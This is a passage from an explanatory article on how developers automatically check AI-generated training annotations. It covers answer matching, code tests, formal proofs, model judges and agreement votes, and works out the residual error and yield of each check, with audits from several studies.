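# Automatic verification of model-generated training data: surviving errors and the cost in data volume

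## What are model-generated training annotations, and why are they checked?

Model-generated training annotations are text that one AI model writes to train another model, such as questions, answers, captions and worked solutions. Each annotation is attached to a training input such as an image, a video or a document. People used to write most of this text by hand, which is expensive and scales especially badly for long worked solutions to problems with diagrams. So developers now have a strong model, the teacher, write the annotations, and train a second, usually smaller model, the student, on them.

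Some of what the teacher model writes is false. The student model learns to reproduce the text it trains on, including the false parts, so developers commonly check the teacher's output automatically and train the student only on what passes. The check has to be automatic because there is too much text for people to read. For example, in *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher write solutions to 2.3 million image questions for a single dataset.

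### One photograph, from file to training example

The example below uses a photograph of some people in an underground car park trying to fit their luggage into a black SUV. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the image chatbot LLaVA, used the same photograph as its worked example. The questions and verdicts below are fictional, but the steps are those of a typical pipeline.

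The teacher model receives the photo and generates a question ("How many people are loading the car?"), an answer ("Three") and a reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. The trace contains the written steps that lead to the answer, in this case that one person stands on the left, one in the middle and one on the right. The model then generates a second question, about the colour of the largest suitcase, and gives the answer "red", although the suitcase is grey.

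Both annotations go to the verifier, the program or model that accepts or rejects them. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe one design in *VisionFoundry*, where they build training sets from computer-generated pictures. They combine each question and answer into one statement and give it, with the picture, to a judge model that can answer only yes or no. For the car park picture, "Three people are loading the car" would get a yes, and "The largest suitcase is red" would get a no if the judge catches the error.

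Annotations that pass the check are used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given example outputs. Developers show the student the photo and the question, have it predict the annotated text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and adjust its parameters so that each token becomes more probable given the photo, the question and the tokens before it. This procedure doesn't test whether the text is true. If the annotation had wrongly described the grey suitcase as red and still passed the check, the student would have been trained to produce "red" in the same way as "three".

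Many pipelines start instead from questions that already have a reference answer, such as exercises from a maths dataset. The teacher then writes only the trace and its own final answer. In rejection sampling, developers draw several outputs per question and keep those whose final answer matches the reference. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) have the teacher produce K attempts at each problem x. The attempts with a correct final answer form the set Y⁺(x), and the rest, Y⁻(x), are discarded. Training on Y⁺ is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues draw 16 attempts per problem, and a problem drops out of the training set if all 16 fail.

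### The vocabulary

A hallucination is a statement in an annotation that the image, video, document or facts do not support, such as the red suitcase. Hallucinations can be more serious in medicine. The verifier in *OphIn-500K* (2026), a dataset of eye images with generated questions and conversations, has instructions to reject invented patient histories and findings not visible in the image.

Ground truth is the reference against which developers check an annotation, such as a human label, a known answer or the result of running a test. The reference can be wrong. Of the car-park photo's five captions, two call the vehicle an SUV and a third calls it a van, so an annotation that names the vehicle correctly could still contradict one of them. Sometimes a model produces the reference. For MMFineReason, Lin and colleagues used a language model to extract answers where a source dataset had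 no explicit answer labels, then checked the teacher's solutions against those answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that correctness is relative to the verifier. A rule-based checker can reject an answer that is equivalent to the reference but written differently, and superficial cues can sway a model that acts as judge.

The verifier can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a wrong annotation that it keeps. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the verifier accepted a statement that a sailboat's bow points left, though the bow in the picture points right. A false reject is a correct annotation that it discards. In another of their examples, the verifier rejected a statement that a forklift faces the camera, though it does.

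Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 annotations and 200 of them are wrong, a raw error rate of 20%. The verifier accepts 20 of the 200 wrong annotations, a false accept rate of 10%, and discards 80 of the 800 correct ones, a false reject rate of 10%. That leaves 740 accepted annotations, so the yield, the share of generated annotations that the filter keeps, is 74%. Of those 740, 20 are wrong, so the residual error rate in the student's training data is about 2.7%. The false accept rate counts the same 20 annotations but divides them by the 200 wrong ones instead of the 740 accepted ones. Developers can change the filter's error rates and yield by adjusting the filter strength, meaning how demanding the acceptance rule is. They can make it stricter by raising the threshold, adding checks, or requiring more judges to agree.

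The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. In *VisionFoundry*, a positive is an accepted sample, so a false positive is a wrong annotation that was accepted. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a positive is an answer flagged as hallucinated, so a false positive is a good answer that was wrongly flagged. An automatic judge in that paper flagged 73 of 138 answers that two human annotators had both cleared, and it still flagged 32 after each answer was cut down to its core. If the judge were used to filter training data, these errors would be false rejects.

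*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "false positive" in a third sense, for solutions that reach the right final answer by flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which the solver computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still correct. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity.

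### Where the errors come from

Some teacher models annotate images without seeing them. When Liu and colleagues made the LLaVA data, they gave GPT-4 only text, consisting of each photo's captions and a list of the objects in it with the coordinates of a box around each one. They told GPT-4 to answer in the tone of an assistant looking at the image, and it wrote 158,000 annotations. This works rather well for the car park photo. The captions mention the underground garage and the black vehicle, and the boxes show how many people there are and roughly where they stand. But the input doesn't include the colour of any suitcase. A teacher told to answer as if it can see the image will sometimes make up details missing from its input. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) examines the LLaVA data and gives examples of such errors in fine-grained details like colour and location.

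To fix this, they showed the pictures to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the new annotations instead of the LLaVA ones raised its score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 35.4 to 40.2. The new annotations were also more detailed, so GPT-4V's access to the images may not explain the whole improvement.

A teacher model that can process images still guesses, and on hard problems it can repeat the same mistake. Deng and colleagues sampled a 7-billion-parameter maths model repeatedly on a large set of problems. It almost always solved about 40% of them and nearly always failed on about 18%. On some of the problems it failed, its wrong answers varied. On others it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, which looks like a fixed misunderstanding. Asking the teacher again may not catch these repeated errors, because it will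 give much the same answer.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known early audit of errors in raw model-generated data. The researchers had GPT-3 write its own instructions, inputs and outputs for 82,000 examples. Their filters checked form, removing problems such as near-duplicates, outputs that merely repeated the input and instructions of odd length, but not whether the outputs were true. One of the researchers then reviewed a random 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was a correct and acceptable response in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%, so nearly half the examples had at least one error.

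The estimate is rough, since it rests on 200 examples and a single annotator, and it is dated, since GPT-3 is far weaker than any teacher a developer would pick today. Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on these examples, errors included, and its score on unfamiliar tasks (measured by word overlap with reference answers) rose from 6.8 to 39.9, which complicates the argument for filtering. Before the training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should, so much of the gain probably came from learning what a response looks like. An example can teach that even if it contains a wrong fact, but the gain leaves open whether such an example can also teach a model to answer correctly.

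### From round trips to million-example pipelines

Researchers were filtering model-generated data for correctness before today's chatbots existed. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on a passage about Boston playing in the first modern World Series in 1903. One model picked "1903" as a possible answer, and a second wrote a question to fit it ("when did the red sox first go to the world series"). A third answered the question from the passage without being given the original answer. Its answer was also 1903, so the example was kept. From 8 million passages, this check kept 2.4 million examples (30%) with one set of models and 3.2 million (40%) with another.

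A manual review found that 39% of 46 examples that had passed the automatic check were correct, compared with 16% of 44 that had failed. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that most of the examples kept were wrong and some of those discarded were correct. Even so, models trained on the filtered examples did better than models trained without the check.

The round-trip check stayed in use as question-writing models improved. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) used GPT-2 to write the questions. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) had GPT-4 answer its own questions a second time, and noted that this improves precision "at the potential expense of some recall".

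Reasoning traces needed a different check because there is no passage in which to look up their steps. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) checked only the final answer. Their model wrote a trace for each question, and they kept the traces that ended in the known answer, fine-tuned on those, and repeated the process with the improved model. The method assumes, as they state, that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces that don't. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a trace leading to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. They called this rationalization, and it is still used. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) describes a set of 113,000 image-reasoning examples in which failed items went back to the teacher with the answer attached.

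*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scaled up the sampling and gave rejection-sampling fine-tuning its name. The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on human-written solutions to grade-school maths problems, then sampled 100 solutions per problem from it. On average 53 of the 100 were correct, but only about five of those used a distinct list of equations, and the researchers trained on these. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when they pooled solutions from several models. Most of the solutions they discarded after the correctness check were correct but repetitive, so a low yield doesn't by itself mean that the model generating the solutions is bad.

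Pipelines from 2026 apply the same methods to images at scale. MMFineReason dropped roughly a fifth of its 2.3 million solutions because the final answer disagreed with the reference, and kept 1.8 million after further cleaning. In *MMVistaReason*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) escalate each hard question through up to three teacher models, with four tries per teacher and a judge model to mark the answers. They keep a trace from the first teacher that succeeds, and they ended up with 528,000. They discard questions that all three teachers fail because these may be too difficult, ambiguous or noisy, though the procedure cannot distinguish between these causes. For videos without human labels, *MLLM-as-an-Annotator* (2026) uses a check similar to the 2019 round trip. A model writes the question, the answer and a description of the visual evidence, and the annotation is accepted only if that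 evidence leads the teacher back to the same answer.

A figure like "a fifth dropped" measures how often a teacher and a reference disagree. It doesn't show how many of the 1.8 million kept solutions are wrong, or how many of the discarded ones were right but were rejected because of a faulty reference or checker. With any filter of this kind, we therefore need to ask which errors survive and how much data is lost.

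## How does an automatic check decide which annotations to keep?

A verifier checks an annotation by comparing it with something else, and that reference largely determines which errors the verifier catches. Developers can use a known answer, the result of running a program, another model's answer, the image itself, or labels that people wrote earlier. Most pipelines run several checks in a row, often starting with the one that takes the least compute, and keep only the annotations that pass all of them.

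### Matching the final answer

The simplest check, used in rejection sampling, compares the teacher's final answer with a known one. A program extracts the answer from the teacher's output, usually from between two marker tags that the prompt requires. Comparing multiple-choice letters or whole numbers takes very little computation. Free-form answers are harder to compare, because "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" can all be correct. Developers either write rules that convert answers to a common form or ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing.

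Lin and colleagues used a language model to check the data for MMFineReason, after two filters that needed less compute. They started with 2.37 million outputs from a large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The first filter checked only form: each output had to have its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and contain at least 100 words. This removed about 86,000 outputs, or 3.6% (the main text gives 1.2%, which doesn't match the paper's table of counts). The second filter flagged any reasoning trace that repeated the same 50-word sequence three or more times, a sign that the model was looping or filling in a template. The researchers discarded or regenerated these traces.

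Only the third filter dealt with correctness. A language model received the question, the reference answer and the teacher's answer, and had to reply "Equivalent" or "Different". The prompt did not include the image, so the model could not check either answer against it. This step dropped about a fifth of the outputs.

The pass rate varied a lot between source datasets. The teacher agreed with the reference on 96% of questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but on only 39% from Raven and 36% from VisualSphinx, two sets of abstract visual puzzles. Lin and colleagues suggest that the puzzles are either very hard or ambiguous. The filter rejects an annotation whether the disagreement comes from a hard question, an ambiguous question or a wrong reference. It therefore shifts the dataset towards the kinds of question that the teacher already answers well.

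Answer matching needs a reference answer for every question, which rules out open-ended tasks such as describing a scene. It also checks only the final answer. In the car park example, a trace that places all three people to the left of the car would still pass if it ended in "Three".

### Running code and checking proofs

When the annotation is a program, developers can run it in an isolated environment on a set of inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. This takes computing time and good tests. Li and colleagues recommend treating the time limit and package versions as part of the training example, since the result can depend on them. A similar check works for AI agents that operate websites or other software. It inspects the state the agent left behind, such as a changed file, instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did.

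Tests only cover the inputs that somebody included. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the code starts with zero as the largest number so far. The function will pass every test that uses positive numbers but wrongly return zero for a list of negative numbers.

Formal proofs don't have this gap. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a program verifies every step of a proof. If the proof compiles, the theorem follows from its assumptions in all cases. But most training problems start out in ordinary language, so a model has to translate them into Lean first, and the proof checker doesn't compare the translation with the original.

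*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) gives an example from the translation of a standard reference library of mathematical functions. The library lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quadrant of the complex plane, in order of their distance from the origin. The translation ordered them by their horizontal coordinate instead. No such ordering exists, because the quadrant contains zeros arbitrarily close to its left edge, so whichever zero is listed first, there is another one further left.

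The assumptions of the translated theorem therefore contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid and compiled without error, but it established nothing about the Fresnel integral. The translation also passed the model judges that compared it with the source. Mei and Douglas caught the error with what they call a vacuity check. They replaced the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and ran the proof again. It still compiled, which showed that the proof didn't depend on what the theorem claimed.

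An accurate translation can also preserve an error in the source. One statement in a dataset called Beyond Compilation concerns any function f that is differentiable on a region around the closed unit disk in the complex plane, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claims that there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1,

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹.

This claim fails for f(z) = eᶻ. With m = 1, the sum is 1 + z, so the left side is |z| and the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². That requires C ≥ 1/|z|, which no fixed C can satisfy as z approaches zero. The translation was labelled correct in the dataset, and every model judge in the comparison accepted it. A numerical check, which evaluates a statement at sample points, found the counterexample. A proof checker would have rejected any attempted proof of this statement, but the dataset has no proofs to compile.

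To see how often such errors survive, Mei and Douglas tested several verifiers on 471 translated statements, of which 289 were wrong, some of them deliberately. A single GPT-5.5 judge accepted 178 statements, and 28 of these were wrong, a residual error rate of 15.7%. A combination of model judges with the numerical and vacuity checks accepted 105 statements, of which 5 were wrong (4.8%), but it rejected 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for the single judge. Since most of the statements in this test were wrong, the residual error rates would probably be lower in a pipeline with a better translator.

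Real collections can contain many of these errors too. RLM25 has 617 pairs from research-level formalization projects, with no correctness labels. The combined checks flagged 373 pairs, and expert review confirmed defects in 205, a third of the dataset.

Compiling a proof is easy, but making sure it proves the right thing is much harder. Mei and Douglas needed two person-months to formalize around 1,000 entries, even with AI agents doing most of the work. Their numerical check can't handle many statements about limits or infinite sums, and it can miss a translation that fails only at a few isolated points.

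### Asking again and requiring agreement

When there is no reference answer, developers can ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and keep the annotation only if enough of the answers agree. The 2019 round-trip check was an early version of this method. Checking for agreement needs no human labels, but eight attempts per question take about eight times as much compute as one.

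This procedure measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. It works well when the model's mistakes are scattered, because no single wrong answer is likely to win the vote. It fails when the mistakes repeat, as they did on some problems when Deng and colleagues sampled a maths model. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in three attempts out of eight and makes the same mistake in four. A majority vote would select the wrong answer and discard the correct ones.

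Using different models helps if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. Some developers also use the majority answer as the reference for training. Li and colleagues note that the labels models produce for themselves can become less accurate as the generated tasks get harder. This is a serious limitation because human references are also hardest to get for hard tasks.

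### Using a model to judge the source

A model judge like the one in *VisionFoundry* checks whether a source, such as an image or a document, supports a claim. Short claims make this easier, because a single verdict on an answer with five claims is hard to interpret if only one is false. The judge doesn't need a reference answer, so it can check captions and conversations that answer matching can't handle.

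Checking claims one at a time takes at least one model call per claim. Developers can save money by putting many claims into one call, but this seems to make the judge less accurate. When Mei and Douglas had GPT-5.5 judge 16 statements at once instead of one, its residual error rate on their own statements rose from 15.7% to 22.2%. It also rose on the two other datasets they tested, and the same happened with Claude Opus 4.6.

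The main weakness of a judge is that it may misread the same details as the teacher. If the teacher mistakes a grey suitcase for a red one in poor light, the judge may make the same mistake. The choice of judge also affects the data. Li and colleagues warn that an apparent improvement can reflect the preferences of one judge, and they recommend publishing the judge's instructions with the data.

Medicine shows why developers use judges anyway. Few eye images come with detailed expert descriptions, and writing them for hundreds of thousands of images would take specialists a very long time. The team behind *OphIn-500K* instead used about 14,000 hours of ophthalmology videos from the web, in which speakers describe the scans on their slides. The pipeline has five main steps:

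1. Software splits each video into episodes, picks the frame most likely to show a retinal scan, and transcribes the speech.
2. A language model copies out the phrases that describe something visible, and separates them from general medical background.
3. A second judge scores the text. To stay in the dataset, it must score at least 3 out of 6 for medical relevance and mention specific details, such as the location of a lesion.
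4. A generator writes questions and answers from the visual phrases. It must return "N/A" if they don't contain enough information.
5. A final verifier rejects outputs that are vague, invented or that refer to the transcript. Experts then review a sample of the remaining data.

The judge in the third step is prompted to rate how well the text could stand in for the image, which it never receives. It can therefore recognize a detailed description of a retina, but not whether the description matches the retina in the image. The text could still get a high score if the speaker was discussing the previous slide or the software picked the wrong frame.

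The speaker's words are still valuable evidence, since they usually come from a specialist who was looking at the scan, but they don't cover everything. The pipeline tried to write three types of question for each image. Yes/no questions survived for 145,252 images, but questions about location survived for only 110,898, probably in part because speakers often point at a feature without saying where it is.

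### Comparing claims with labels and detected objects

Many images already have human labels, such as captions or boxes around objects. A program can extract the objects that an annotation mentions and look them up in these labels. If an image has no labels, developers can run an object detector, a model that finds objects from a list of categories and draws a box around each. Detection takes little enough compute to run on millions of images.

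For the car park photo, such labels could confirm the answer "Three" but couldn't show that "red" is wrong. If the developer keeps claims that the labels don't cover, hallucinations get through, but discarding those claims removes many correct details. Detectors also make errors. If a detector misses a small or partly hidden bag, a correct mention of the bag will look like a hallucination.

Human labels can also be wrong. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of two widely used benchmarks for checking claims against documents. The audit found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

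FaithLens is itself a model judge that labels whether a document supports a claim and explains the label. To train it, Si and colleagues started with 35,554 document-claim pairs that already had labels, some from people and some from earlier synthetic data. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, generated a reasoning trace, an explanation and its own label for each pair. Three filters then kept 11,929 examples (34%).

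The first filter compared the teacher's label with the existing one and discarded every example where they differed. This removed 14,258 examples, or 40%, which is surprisingly many given that the same teacher scored 84.4 out of 100 on cleaned benchmarks for this task. The training examples may be harder than the benchmarks, or many of their labels may be wrong, but the filter discards examples with differing labels in either case.

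The second filter tested the explanations using perplexity, a number that falls as a model assigns a higher probability to a piece of text. For a label that is a single token with probability p, the perplexity is 1/p. Si and colleagues took the model they were about to train and measured its perplexity on the correct label twice, first with the document, claim and reasoning trace, and then with the explanation added. They kept an example only if

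PPL(label | document, claim, trace, explanation) < PPL(label | document, claim, trace).

For instance, if an explanation raised the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.8, the perplexity would fall from 2 to 1.25 and the example would stay. The test removed another 4,363 examples. It measures whether an explanation makes the correct label easier to predict, not whether the explanation is true, so one that only states the label or supports it with an invented reason could pass.

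The third filter selected for diversity. The researchers grouped the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each. They showed the model each candidate example before each of these ten, and kept the candidate if it lowered the perplexity of the correct label on at least five. This filter removed 5,004 examples, more than the explanation test did, though it wasn't designed to find errors. So a low yield can be partly due to filtering for goals other than accuracy.

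Comparing the labels before testing for diversity saves compute. Comparing two labels takes almost none, while the diversity test requires running the model on all ten central examples for each candidate.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

A trace can reach the right answer through a false step, so some developers check the steps separately. Li and colleagues describe several ways to do this. For the PRM800K dataset, people labelled individual steps, and developers can train a model on such labels to score new traces. Another method, Math-Shepherd, avoids human labels by having a model continue the solution many times from each step. If most continuations reach the known answer, the step gets a high score.

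Both methods take a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step trace means generating 80 partial solutions to check one annotation. The continuation method can also give a high score to a false step if the model tends to correct the mistake later, and a low score to a valid step if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

A cheaper option is to have a model judge read the whole trace. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, used this approach to build a set of short reasoning traces. They started with questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. GPT-5.1 wrote several candidate traces for each question, and then GPT-5.1 also acted as the verifier, with the correct answer in its prompt. It had to give three separate true-or-false verdicts:

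- **Visual claims:** everything the trace says about the image must have visible support. A trace fails if it estimates a length by eye and then uses it as a fact.
- **Reasoning:** each step must follow from the problem, the visible evidence or established knowledge. Circular arguments fail, and so do traces that use the correct answer as a premise.
- **Final answer:** the answer must mean the same as the reference, though the wording or units can differ.

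The check kept a trace only if all three verdicts were true. The final dataset had 8,936 examples with images and 5,788 with text only. Generating and verifying all the project's data, including a larger set of rewritten traces, cost about $670 in model fees, around 5% of the project's $13,200 total computing cost. At that price, the main obstacle to checking the reasoning is the judge's reliability.

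### Ground truth or mere agreement?

Xu and colleagues' pipeline gives separate verdicts on the final answer, the visual claims and the reasoning. The final answer must match a reference that existed before GPT-5.1 wrote anything, so the check can catch a wrong answer. The only check on the visual claims and the reasoning is GPT-5.1's second reading of the same problem. If it misreads a diagram the same way twice and the answer is still right, the trace passes.

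Replacing the verifier with a model from another company reduces this risk, but it's hard to know by how much without human labels. Xu and colleagues ran a related test on the judge that scored the student's attempts later in training. At three points in training, they had GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash rescore 1,000 questions with 16 attempts each. The new scores correlated at about 0.94 with those of the original judge, a Qwen model. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one company's model. But all three judges compared the attempts with the same reference traces, which GPT-5.1 had written and approved, so an error in those traces could affect all three judges' scores even if they agreed closely.

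A check that uses a different kind of evidence can find errors that model judges miss. In the Beyond Compilation dataset, Mei and Douglas's numerical check flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct. Experts found defects in all 41, and the model judges had missed many of them. Calculating both sides of an equation doesn't depend on how a model interprets the text, so the check is unlikely to repeat a model's misreading.

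A reference answer isn't always independent. A language model extracted some of MMFineReason's reference answers from existing solutions. If a person wrote the solution, the answer is still independent of the teacher, apart from extraction errors, but if another model wrote it, answer matching only tests whether two models agree.

| Check | Evidence used | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer match | Known answer | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer; wrong references |
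| Code tests | Expected outputs | Inputs that the tests leave out |
| Formal proof check | Rules of logic | A mistranslated problem |
| Repeated answers | Agreement within or between models | Mistakes that the answers share |
| Model judge | The source, as the judge interprets it | Details that teacher and judge both misread |
| Labels or object detector | Human labels or detected objects | Anything without a label, such as colour; missed objects |
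| Step-by-step check | Human labels, sampled continuations or a model's verdict | False steps that later steps correct; mistakes that the judge shares |

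## How can the surviving error rate be calculated and measured?

A developer who knows a check's blind spots knows which errors to expect in the accepted data, but not how many. That number depends on three rates: the raw error rate e, the false accept rate a and the false reject rate b.

A share e of all generated annotations is wrong, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of these, so wrong annotations that pass make up ea of the total. The remaining 1 − e are correct, and the verifier accepts a fraction 1 − b of them. Adding the two gives the yield:

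y = ea + (1 − e)(1 − b)

Dividing the wrong annotations that pass by the yield gives the residual error rate r:

r = ea / y

The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds, meaning the number of wrong annotations per correct one:

r / (1 − r) = e / (1 − e) × a / (1 − b)

The earlier example of 1,000 annotations had one wrong annotation for every four correct ones, and wrong ones passed a ninth as often (10% against 90%). That left one wrong annotation for every 36 correct ones, so 2.7% of the annotations that passed were wrong, as before.

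A filter lowers the error rate only if a is smaller than 1 − b. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct examples and 90% of incorrect ones discards a tenth of the data and leaves the error rate unchanged.

### Two audits with almost the same yield

Filling in the formula requires checking both accepted and rejected annotations against a better reference. Two 2026 projects did this and got very different results.

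In Zhou and colleagues' VisionFoundry pipeline, GPT-5.2 generates a question, an answer and a detailed description of a picture in which that answer is true. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image then generates the picture from the description. Most errors therefore arise when the picture doesn't match the description, for instance when a boat points the wrong way. The verifier, Gemini-3-Pro, is instructed to ignore minor details and gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is no, the pipeline can edit the picture and try again.

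For the audit, the researchers ran the pipeline until it had accepted 100 examples, which took 140 attempts, and checked all 140 by hand. The verifier had accepted 99 correct examples and 1 wrong one, and rejected 10 correct and 30 wrong ones.

The second audit is from *MLLM-as-an-Annotator*, where a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, annotates videos to train a copy of itself. The annotator writes a multiple-choice question, an answer and two or three sentences describing what the video shows. A frozen copy of the same model, called the self-teacher, then answers the question four times, given the video and the description, which the prompt introduces as "Notes from another viewer". The check, called the Teacher-Answer gate, keeps the annotation only if all four answers match the annotator's.

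The researchers tested the gate on 493 questions with human-annotated answers from three video datasets. Before the gate, 60.9% of the annotator's answers were correct (about 300 correct and 193 wrong). Of the 363 answers that passed, 74.9% were correct (about 272 correct and 91 wrong).

| | VisionFoundry | Teacher-Answer gate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations audited | 140 | 493 |
| Raw error rate (e) | 22% | 39% |
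| False accept rate (a) | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 47% (91 of 193) |
| False reject rate (b) | 9.2% (10 of 109) | 9.3% (28 of 300) |
| Yield (y) | 71% | 74% |
| Residual error rate (r) | 1% | 25% |

The two filters discard correct data at the same rate and keep nearly the same share of what they receive, but their residual error rates differ 25-fold. Of these figures, dataset papers often report only the yield (the share kept), and a reader given only that figure here would have thought the filters were about equally good.

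Most of the gap comes from the false accept rate, and only a small part comes from the raw error rates. If VisionFoundry's verifier had been applied to data with the gate's 39% raw error rate, with its own a and b unchanged, the surviving error rate would have been about 2%. With VisionFoundry's 22% raw error rate, the gate would still have left about 13% wrong.

### Why one check misses so much more

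The most likely reason is that the gate uses the same model to check its own work, so both copies will tend to misread the same details. In VisionFoundry, the image generator makes the mistake and a different model checks for it. Both models come from Google, but drawing a boat facing the wrong way and misreading a drawn boat are different errors, so there is less reason to expect them to coincide.

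The notes may make this worse. They describe the evidence for the annotator's answer, so when the answer is wrong, the notes are often wrong in the same way. The self-teacher can still produce an answer that conflicts with the notes, because it also has the video. In one example, the notes described a person stirring a bowl twice, but one of the four answers differed, and the gate rejected the annotation.

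The gate still did better than a filter based on agreement between sampled answers, which the researchers set to keep the same number of annotations. Of the annotations this vote kept, 68.9% were correct. That means about 113 wrong answers survived the vote, compared with 91 for the gate, and the vote discarded about 17% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for the gate.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. VisionFoundry's verifier confirms one simple fact in a picture made to show it, while a question about a video can depend on a few short moments. Even a much stronger verifier can have a high false accept rate on hard visual questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge other models' answers to 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with images. It accepted 40.2% of the wrong answers and rejected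 15.6% of the correct ones. This is close to the gate's performance, though somewhat worse on correct answers.

So there are at least three possible explanations (a shared model, leading notes and harder questions), and the two audits can't separate them. Having Gemini-3-Pro check the same 493 video answers, with and without the notes, would help considerably to tell them apart.

The gate's 25% figure could overstate the error in the data that the student receives. In training, the annotator writes its own questions, and it may choose ones that it can answer more reliably than those in the human-annotated datasets used for the test.

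### What the checks did for training

Both projects also trained models with and without the check. Zhou and colleagues compared training on 1,000 verified examples with training on 1,000 unfiltered examples of one task, recognizing orientation and direction. The student, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored higher with verified data on all five benchmarks reported, by 0.3 points (reading text in images) to 2.6 points (visual maths). Training on the unfiltered data lowered its score on three of the five.

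These gains are modest if the audit is representative of the unfiltered set, because about 220 of that set's 1,000 examples would have been wrong. The error rate may have been even higher on this task, since both published examples of the verifier's mistakes, the sailboat and the forklift, are about which way something faces.

A further experiment makes the verifier's accuracy look less important. Zhou and colleagues switched to an open-source image generator and replaced Gemini-3-Pro with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model they then trained. Gemini's data gave better results on two benchmarks, by 0.3 and 1.1 points, and Qwen's data gave better results on three, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They didn't audit Qwen's verdicts, so its false accept rate is unknown, but a 3-billion-parameter model is probably a less accurate judge than Gemini-3-Pro. Perhaps a few extra errors per hundred examples do little harm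 to a model that is mainly learning to look at spatial details.

For the Teacher-Answer gate, the student's average over ten video benchmarks was 48.2 before training, 51.0 after training without the gate and 51.9 after training with it. The gate therefore accounts for 0.9 of the 3.7 points gained. Its contribution is a bit more impressive because the student probably had more questions per training step without the gate, when none were discarded for disagreement. But training on the ungated data still produced the other 2.8 points, even though, going by the audit, more than a third of the answers in that data were wrong.

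### The same check on harder material

A residual error rate belongs to a verifier and a set of annotations together. VisionFoundry's verifier left 1% wrong when 22% of its input was wrong. With the same a and b but a raw error rate of 60%, the formula gives

r = 0.6 × 0.032 / (0.6 × 0.032 + 0.4 × 0.908) ≈ 5%

and the yield falls to 38%. At a raw error rate of 90%, the residual error would be about 24%, nearly as high as the gate's. The verifier hasn't become any worse in these calculations. There are more wrong annotations to let through and fewer correct ones to dilute them.

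GPT-5.5's results on MMMU-Pro are a real example of this. It was right in 70% of its verdicts, which together with its two error rates implies that about 59% of the answers it checked were wrong. If a developer had kept only the answers it accepted, about 40% of the resulting dataset would have been wrong.

In practice, a and b also change with the material. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that in *Variation in Verification* (2026) a model judging answers without a reference rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If VisionFoundry's verifier had a false reject rate of 49% on the harder material above, the residual error would be nearly 9% instead of 5%, because removing correct annotations raises the share of wrong ones.

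As the model that writes the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%, so the false accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones seem more convincing.

A rise in the false accept rate can cancel out the benefit of a better teacher. Suppose a developer replaces a teacher that is wrong 40% of the time with one that is wrong 20% of the time, and the false accept rate rises from 32% to 83% while the false reject rate stays at 10%. The yield rises from 67% to 89%, but the residual error only falls from 19.2% to 18.7%. A developer who changes the teacher, the subject or the difficulty of the questions needs a new audit.

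### Why a second filter helps less than expected

One way to lower the false accept rate is to add a second verifier and keep only the annotations that both accept. If each verifier accepts 10% of wrong annotations, both will accept just 1% only if their errors are independent, meaning that a wrong annotation accepted by the first is no more likely than any other wrong annotation to be accepted by the second.

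If they aren't independent, the share of wrong annotations that pass both verifiers is

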